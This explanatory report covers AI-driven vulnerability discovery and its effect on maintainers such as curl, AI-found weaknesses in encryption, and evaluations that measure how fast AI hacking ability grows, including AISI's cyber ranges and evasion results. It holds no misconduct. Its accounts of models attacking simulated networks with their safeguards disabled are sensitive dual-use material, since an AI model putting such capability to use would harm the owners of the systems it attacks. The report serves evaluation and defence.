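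In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. A month later, it reported that these organisations had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, but it did not say how many they had fixed. Mozilla reported that it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

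Anthropic's scans of open-source software are the most fully documented. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) posted some of the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
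| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the pace. It sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled in just over five months, from about 1,500 to 4,460. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days that they usually get before a finder publishes the details, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The 90 days can no longer explain much, because even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 970 of those flaws would still have been unpatched in November. The number of neglected dangers is lower than that,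 because some maintainers will have decided that a flaw was not worth fixing, and some of the May reports were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates from the November totals.

Outsiders can check only part of this record. In June the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories while its dashboard listed only 27 fixed flaws. Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until the disclosure period ends, but publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in advance. Anyone can later use the fingerprint to verify that Anthropic did not alter its description of the flaw, but not that the description was right.

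### What maintainers accepted

The curl project, whose file-transfer program DARPA had used in its contest, publishes its decisions on the reports it receives. In May 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported the results of a Mythos Preview scan of curl on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. The scan listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug, and rejected the other three, which described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation.

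Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, but Mythos Preview's scan of curl was a hard test because fixes prompted by other AI tools had already removed the easier flaws. daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) also records that three earlier tools, from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. An engineer from Trail of Bits, the company that came second in DARPA's contest, then spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. Stenberg's *Daniel's week, June 12, 2026* (2026) reports that the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

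In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

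Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real defect, close to the 94% that the security firms confirmed across all projects. But curl's maintainers accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities. The firms' rate is higher because they count a finding as confirmed if the bug is real, even when maintainers are unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Models were much better at finding defects than at judging whether they mattered. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) complained about AI reports that depend on sequences of options nobody is likely to use.

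Curl may be an extreme case, since people have scrutinised it for decades and the project had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Other projects had more serious flaws. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and agreed with the rating for 1,094 (62%). They found that the model had overrated the severity of real flaws (28% of findings) much more often than it had raised false alarms (9%).

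### From a report to an installed fix

A confirmed vulnerability report does not protect anyone until developers write a patch, release it and get it onto users' computers. A machine can check part of the work at each of these steps.

| Step | What a machine can check | What people usually decide |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Whether the supplied input triggers the flaw | Whether the flaw is new, and how much harm it could do |
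| Patch | Whether the input still triggers the flaw, and whether existing tests pass | Whether the cause is gone and normal behaviour is intact |
| Release | Whether the new version builds and passes its tests | When to publish, and whom to warn beforehand |
| Installation | Which version a computer is running | When to interrupt work for an update |

Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described how a team of seven maintainers handled reports of suspected vulnerabilities. Somebody usually replied within an hour. Assessing a report then took a few hours to several days and usually involved several people. If the vulnerability was real, the team agreed on its severity with the person who reported it, wrote a patch and prepared a public explanation. The fix for a minor flaw went into the public code without any mention of security and waited up to eight weeks for the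 next release. The team held back the fix for a serious flaw until about 48 hours before release, because anyone reading the public code could learn about the flaw from the fix.

Chrome's developers have automated much more of this work. Sorting a report used to take a person from five minutes to more than half an hour. Google's system now filters out spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the flaw, gives it a severity rating and assigns it to a developer, who can change the rating. Other agents write several candidate fixes, criticise them and add tests before a developer reviews the result. Google estimates that the automated sorting saves developers hundreds of hours a month.

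To make automatic ratings possible, Google clarified its severity guidelines and encouraged developers to record which parts of the code should trust which others. In this way, people turned some of the judgement in triage into rules a machine could apply. Google has not published how often the automatic ratings are wrong, so it's hard to say how much of that judgement the rules captured.

Installing a fix is the easiest step to check, but it can still be one of the slowest. Google says triage, repair, testing and release take one or two days, but the fix has no effect until the user restarts Chrome, which people put off because it interrupts their work. Google is therefore trying two security releases a week and developing a way to replace parts of Chrome while it is running. Curl's maintainers have much less control over when people update, because curl is built into cars, televisions and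 other companies' software.

### From bad reports to too many good ones

In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four vulnerability reports a week. Many of the reports that followed were confident, machine-written nonsense, which curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called slop. In one week in December, the project received twelve reports through HackerOne, a website for reporting flaws privately. *Daniel's week, December 20, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025) recorded that the team had confirmed none of them. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) described the decision as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

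Within two months the reports had improved. The share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities rose to about 15% or 16%, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). That was at least as high as in 2024, before the flood of AI-written reports. Nearly every report now showed signs of AI use. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

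Better reports created more work because the curl team had to investigate detailed, plausible claims, while it could quickly dismiss a report about a function that did not exist. Stenberg (2026) wrote in the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing each issue took hours to days, and that the fix was usually quick once the team had confirmed the flaw. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. During one stretch in October, it received about ten a day (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*). Even at four hours each, ten reports a day would keep five people busy full time.

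From 26 October, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that more volunteers could help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledged that this would give attackers slightly longer to use those flaws, but saw no way to avoid it. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejected suggestions to ignore AI-made reports, because the reports were typically correct and ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users exposed.

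By March 2026, Chrome had already received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025, so Google refocused its rewards on reports that add to what its own tools find and that its automated system can easily process.

Anthropic's reports added to the workload of open-source maintainers, some of whom asked the company to slow down. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 flaws, out of 530 serious ones reported, that maintainers had patched by then, so it is weak evidence of how long the rest would take.

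Many companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies can change their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. The backlog is therefore partly a result of staffing and doesn't by itself show that AI is bad at repair. However, neither Google nor Anthropic has published how many of these patches later turned out to be wrong. In the experiments on flaws from DARPA's contest, many patches that passed every test were still wrong.

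### Who benefits from cheap discovery

Google argues that every flaw found and fixed leaves attackers one fewer way in. Developers can also scan new code before releasing it, and in May Google's tools kept more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching Chrome's users. Anthropic expects important software to become far more secure in the long run, as developers catch more flaws before release. Curl's record is also somewhat reassuring. Its maintainers last published a high-severity vulnerability in October 2023, and increasingly powerful searches since then had found only lesser flaws.

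But attackers can run the same searches, and they don't need to wait for anyone to write a patch. Stenberg warned in April that this was probably a good time for them. The many duplicate reports support that warning, because if several people with similar tools independently find the same flaw, an attacker with those tools probably could too. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, as the 2008 research on comparing old and patched programs showed. Stenberg has noticed that researchers now run AI over each new set of curl fixes, looking for similar mistakes or gaps in the repairs.

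Duplicates also strengthen the argument for searching, because they suggest that defenders are finding the flaws that attackers would have found. The benefit then depends on how quickly the fix reaches users. Suppose attackers have a steady chance per day of finding a particular flaw. If AI makes them ten times as fast, defenders must cut the time to an installed fix to a tenth to keep the risk during that period the same. Chrome, which releases its own updates every few days, might manage something like that, but a volunteer project whose code is built into other companies' products almost certainly can't. Easier discovery may therefore make the best-maintained software safer and much of the rest more dangerous, at least for some years. Anthropic describes the current period, with rapid discovery and slow patching, as one of new risks.

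### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, and developers can't fix these by correcting a line of code. On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography from its unreleased Claude models. Lattice cryptography is a leading type of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The main result was a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematical problem behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Other results strengthened the case for a less efficient type of lattice system.

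Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack would need far more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The result still mattered because it showed that the security of scaled-up versions could grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

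The panel expected others to improve the attack soon and left open whether that would ever threaten the standards. It still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far fewer resources. The cryptographers had themselves used AI models to help estimate the attack's cost. Writing for Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) agreed in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the results weakened the mathematics behind the two standards only slightly.

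On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This announcement was harder to assess because the companies did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had already told the US government.

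Independent cryptographers therefore could not examine these findings as CIRG had examined the lattice results. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately. On the same day, it and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the mixed messages had left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the problem was. CyberScoop, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), interpreted the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent.

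The replacement for the weakened cryptography already exists, so most of the remaining work is installing it across the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details of the weaknesses, had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now but have moved that date up to the first half of 2027.

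## How fast AI's measured hacking ability has grown

The software, rules and budgets changed between DARPA's contests, so their results can't be used to measure how fast AI was improving at security work. To compare old and new models on the same scale, several research groups have since 2025 used the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. On this scale, AI's hacking ability doubled roughly every five months from late 2024 to early 2026. Two models from April 2026 did so well that the tests could barely measure their ability.

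### From task times to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which covers mainly software tasks. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It also runs an AI agent six times on each task and records how often the agent succeeds. Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that falls from near 100% towards zero as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from 15 minutes to 30 counts as much as going from four hours to eight. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or, for a stricter standard, 80%.

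One way to write the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent solves eight of ten tasks that take experts 15 minutes, five of ten that take an hour and two of ten that take four hours. A curve with *h* = 60 minutes and *b* = 1 fits these results exactly. For the 15-minute tasks, it gives 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. The agent's 50% horizon is an hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Now suppose a model released ten months later solves eight of ten hour-long tasks, and its curve also has *b* = 1. Both horizons have quadrupled, which is two doublings in ten months, so the doubling time is five months.

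A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of an agent using GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

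METR also doesn't count a task as long if people could split it into independent pieces. Searching thousands of files for one flaw might take a person months, but many agents can share the search, so success is weak evidence about a model's time horizon. The measure may therefore miss much of what has made language models so productive at finding vulnerabilities.

### How quickly the horizon doubled

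The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies this method to self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit security weaknesses. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025.

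In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by eight and the faster one by about 34. The newer estimate didn't depend on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

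Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, found similar growth in a separate study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. In June 2025, Peters, a founder of the group, had made a rougher estimate of about five months.

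| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters, as of June 2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, since late 2024, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

The recent rates agree fairly well, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. The horizons are much harder to compare. Peters estimated that the best models of June 2025 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans six minutes, while Lyptus put the best models of February 2026 at about three hours. Joining the two figures would imply a doubling about every seven weeks, far faster than either study found in its own data. Peters gave each model only one attempt per task,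 relied heavily on AI help to estimate human times and took all the longer tasks from capture-the-flag contests. Forecasters can use the growth within one series, but a trend drawn across different series can reflect differences in method as well as in ability.

Errors in the human times don't necessarily change the measured growth rate. If experts needed twice as long as AISI assumed on every task, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. An error confined to the long tasks would change the growth rate, and those tasks have the weakest data. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human timings for any of them.

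The institute also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A fixed limit makes old and new models easier to compare, but it understates what they can do. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's recent growth rate, an increase that large would take about ten months. AISI found that recent models gain the most from higher limits, so its own limit probably understates the growth rate as well.

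More fundamentally, near-perfect scores made time horizons hard to estimate. Under the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the institute removed the cap. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours. When a model solves almost everything, no task is hard enough to show where it starts to fail, so a horizon of 20 hours fits its results about as well as one of 200. METR likewise calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Researchers can fix this only with longer tasks, which take more expert time to build and calibrate.

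### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Models may use far more tokens in these tests. One range, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack on a company network that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. That version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

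The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* noted that an earlier version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI reasonably concluded that a developer can noticeably improve a model without releasing a new one. But with ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ in their number of completions by at least as much as these two did about a quarter of the time.

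Both ranges started the attacker inside the network, and neither had defenders. The institute therefore spent five months building a harder range. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time.

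*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its architecture. The models started without login details, and nobody had planted a way in. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

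*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's chief executive had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". Twelve successes in 12 runs are also strong evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 only about one time in twenty.

The test was easier than AISI intended because a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines in front of them. AISI had also switched off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards as well, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. But better tools, larger budgets or human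 guidance might have improved the results.

Results on Zero Energy can't be added to the time-horizon series, because AISI has no measure of how long human attackers would need to complete it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI calls the range significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much. AISI also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

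The jump from no successes to all successes on a single range makes progress look more sudden than it probably was, because a model that can do almost every step may score zero, the same as a model that can do only a few. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the newer GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the older model solved 34 of them (15%) and the newer one 86 (38%). That is a large improvement, but the older model could already solve some of the challenges, and the newer one still failed most of them. Neither solved any in the hardest group.

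Irregular's results also show how poorly people can predict which challenges will be hard for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges Irregular had labelled easy and 17% of those labelled hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones.

### AI against people in capture the flag

Contests compare people and machines more directly because both attempt the same challenges. When Mayhem entered DEF CON's human contest in 2016, it came last. By 2025, AI agents were beating most of the people they faced. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* described two contests that Palisade Research organised for thousands of participants. One team spent about 500 hours building its agent, while another spent 17 hours improving the instructions it gave to existing models.

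In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box gave 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams that used AI. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio fell to 1.69. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that one human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. The best AI teams worked three to four times faster, however. If AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time is roughly right, this result was out of date within months.

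In 2026, Tang, Janis and colleagues ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges, so no model could have seen the answers in its training data (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026). They tested 12 combinations of agent software and model on the same challenges, without human help. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 to run.

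That result has two weaknesses. The researchers compared the best of 12 entries with the human teams, which gives the machines some benefit from luck. Also, 17 of the 41 contestants in the study had never entered such a contest before, so second place in this field is a much weaker result than second place at DEF CON.

The same contest provides evidence on the division of labour that Brumley proposed after the 2016 contest, in which people decide where to look and machines supply speed and precision. Contestants in the study had an AI assistant, and many handed it whole tasks as time ran short. Tang and colleagues found that people often limited the assistant's performance by giving it poor instructions or too little information. Agents that directed their own work avoided this problem and outscored most of the teams, though people still did better on some challenges that required a lot of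 interaction with a running system. The researchers recommend letting an agent do most of the work while people check it and step in occasionally, which is a smaller role for people than Brumley proposed.

Top teams made up only of humans are becoming hard to find, which makes it difficult to compare AI with people. At Hack The Box's main 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams included AI agents. Accounts registered to agents earned only 4.6% of the points, but that share may leave out answers that people found with AI and submitted themselves. Over two years, the median time at which teams solved a challenge fell from 26 hours into the event to 13.8 hours. Hack The Box could not say how much of this was due to AI, because the challenges and contestants had also changed. Some organisers have responded with bans. EPFL (2026), a Swiss university, allowed no language models in the final of its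 contest, which would give future comparisons a cleaner human baseline.

DEF CON's contest in August 2026 left open how the best people compare with machines. Over three days, teams attacked one another's systems and defended their own. Blue Water, a combined team, won with 578,103 points, ahead of 0x4b52 with 454,797, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team. There appears to be no published score for a fully automated entrant, nor any account of how much the leading teams relied on AI. The contest therefore provides no result to compare directly with Mayhem's last place, even though AI has clearly overtaken the average contestant elsewhere.

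### Live defenders and other missing tests

Nobody tried to stop the AI in any of the time-horizon tasks or simulated networks. AISI acknowledged that a model could set off any number of alarms on The Last Ones without penalty. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them.

Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an attacker at each of 32 steps. An attacker that would otherwise always succeed would then get through only about 19% of the time. A perfect score on an undefended network is therefore a poor guide to the chance of breaking into any particular defended one. This may not reassure defenders much, since an attacker who can run an AI cheaply can try many companies. Attacks on ten similar networks would succeed at least once about 88% of the time.

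Limited evidence suggests that AI's ability to avoid detection has improved more slowly. On the evasion challenges in Irregular's set of 22 narrower challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 51% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 52%. Between the same two models, the success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. With so few challenges, the evasion result could reflect the particular ones Irregular chose, but it is still a reason not to assume that evasion improves at the same rate as the skills that AISI and Lyptus track. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, which should provide better evidence.

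The tests also leave out much of the judgement that security work requires. The security firm XBOW rated Mythos Preview "excellent" or "good" at several kinds of vulnerability detection, but only "fair" at threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). It rated the model "mediocre" at judging whether commands were safe, commenting "Technically right, practically wrong", as The Decoder reported. One company's grades for one model can't show whether judgement is improving more slowly, but they do show that a model can be excellent at what a time horizon measures but unreliable at related work.

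Finally, a model's score when working alone doesn't measure its uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI than without it. AISI did not measure uplift in the Zero Energy test. People have already used models with short time horizons in serious attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly 30 targets. Peters cites the company's estimate that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. At the time, the 80% horizon of a leading Anthropic model was 16 minutes on AISI's tasks. People directed the campaign and did the rest, so the attackers did not need an AI that could complete a long attack by itself.

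## Why a checkable success signal should speed progress

The tasks on which AI's measured hacking ability has doubled every few months can all be graded automatically. Several writers think the two are connected, because developers can train an AI much more easily when the results are easy to check.

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the best-known version of this thesis in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei started from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a sudoku that takes an hour to solve can be checked in a moment. Under what Wei calls verifier's law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: objective truth (people agree on what a good solution is), speed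 (a check takes seconds), scalability (many checks can run at once), low noise (the result of a check closely matches the solution's real quality), and continuous reward (a checker can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them).

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy reached a similar view by comparing AI with earlier computing. In the 1980s, the best clue to whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down the job's rules, as with bookkeeping. Now, he argued, the best clue is whether an AI can practise the job. The AI must be able to start again after each attempt (resettable), make many attempts (efficient) and get an automatic score for each one (rewardable). For other work, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills carry over from elsewhere.

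Wei's five properties are about checking a result, while two of Karpathy's three are about attempting the task. The difference matters for keeping a cyber reasoning system running unattended, because success is easy to check but each attempt takes a long time.

The table grades three security tasks on Wei's properties, using the evidence from DARPA's contests and from real software.

| Property | Finding a flaw | Patching it | Judging a report |
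|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Strong: the program crashes or it doesn't | Fairly strong: informed reviewers rarely disagree | Mixed: people may agree that a flaw is real but not on how much it matters |
| Fast | Strong: usually seconds | Mixed: tests take minutes, human review much longer | Weak: often hours or days |
| Scalable | Strong: many computers can run inputs at once | Mixed: tests scale but reviewers don't | Weak: most reports need informed people |
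| Low noise | Strong for crashes, though the absence of a crash proves little | Weak: wrong patches often pass the tests | Weak: a crash can confirm a report, but no test can reliably dismiss one |
| Continuous reward | Mixed: reaching new code is a sign of progress | Mixed: a patch can pass some of the tests | Weak: severity ratings exist, but people dispute them |

### Searching with a checker

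A checker can turn a rare success into a reliable one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

An agent that triggers a flaw in 1% of its attempts has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300. Without a checker, those 300 attempts are close to useless, because someone would have to pick out about three good answers from nearly 300 bad ones. Taking the most common answer doesn't help when the right one is rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) collected 10,000 answers to each of a set of maths problems and found many problems that the model could solve but rarely did.

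The formula can make search look more powerful than it is. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance per attempt of finding each flaw in half of a set, and no chance of finding the rest. Its average chance is still 1%, but 300 attempts at each flaw will find only about half of the set.

Checks along the way help even more than a check at the end. Suppose a task has three steps, and the agent gets each one right one time in ten. With only a final check, it needs 1,000 complete attempts on average. If it can check each step before going on, it needs about ten tries per step, or 30 in all. This is why Wei's fifth property matters, and why Heelan gave each stage of exploit writing its own measure of progress.

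Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that checkability helps both when developers train a model and when the model does the work. An agent can write its own tests and fix whatever fails, so one bad decision seldom ruins the project. The post divides tasks into those the AI can check for itself, those that only its trainers can readily check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. It suggests that performance differs much more between the first two groups than between the last two. If so, much of AI's advantage on checkable work comes from trial and error during the task and would not carry over to work the AI can't check, however much developers trained it. The post bases this on its author's experience with AI agents, not on a controlled comparison.

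A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offered another explanation. Many of these tasks, including vulnerability discovery, are also easy to divide among a large team in which each person knows little about the whole project. The two explanations overlap, because such a team needs tests to show whose work succeeded. But if ease of division explains most of AI's advantage, AI should be less impressive on tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide, such as proving a theorem that depends on one new idea.

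### Training on checked attempts

Unlike search, training changes the model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like the ones that scored above average.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how fast such a model should improve. Let *q* be its current success rate, and let *J* be the share of good attempts the checker accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. A perfect checker has a *J* of 1, and one that guesses has a *J* of 0. In their simplified model, success grows at the rate

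*η* × *J* × *q*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> ÷ *σ*,

where *η* is the size of each training step and *σ* measures how much the rewards vary. If *q* is zero, the rate is zero. A model that never succeeds gives the checker nothing to reward, so even a perfect checker can't teach it. With a perfect checker, the formula also implies that a model improves about 127 times as fast at a 50% success rate as at 1%.

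A model learns little from tasks it rarely solves. If it succeeds 1% of the time and makes eight attempts per task, all eight will fail in 92% of cases. Every attempt then gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the same point in terms of information. A pass-or-fail result carries the most information, one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question), when the model passes half the time. At a 1% pass rate, it carries about 0.08 bits on average.

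Whether a task is suitable for training therefore depends on the model as well as the checker. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes successive OpenAI models' attempts to reproduce an experiment with 14 requirements. Until GPT-5, nearly every attempt failed to get the whole experiment right, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years earlier. In 2023 the attempts were so poor that scores on the same checklist would hardly have separated better ones from worse, and the task would have looked impossible to train on.

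### When the checker is wrong

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts and 1% of them are correct. The checker accepts all 100 correct attempts, but also 1% of the 9,900 wrong ones, which is 99. About half of the accepted attempts are wrong, even though the checker misjudged less than 1% of all attempts.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general formula. If the checker accepts a share *T* of right answers and a share *F* of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

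*pT* ÷ (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

With the same checker, 92% of accepted answers are right when the agent succeeds 10% of the time, but only 9% when it succeeds 0.1% of the time. A checker that works well on easy tasks can therefore accept mostly wrong answers on hard ones, even if its error rate stays the same.

Running an unreliable checker repeatedly doesn't necessarily help. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 60% of the wrong answers each have a 75% chance of passing the checker on any one run. A majority vote over many runs accepts those answers almost every time, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% to 50%.

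More attempts can't solve the problem, because they also produce wrong answers that pass. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write at least 200 solutions for each programming problem, then ran the solutions that passed the basic tests through a much fuller set. Weaker models' solutions failed the fuller tests more often. Even with unlimited retries, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. When the researchers penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. The models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model. Proof checkers don't have this limit because they accept only valid proofs.

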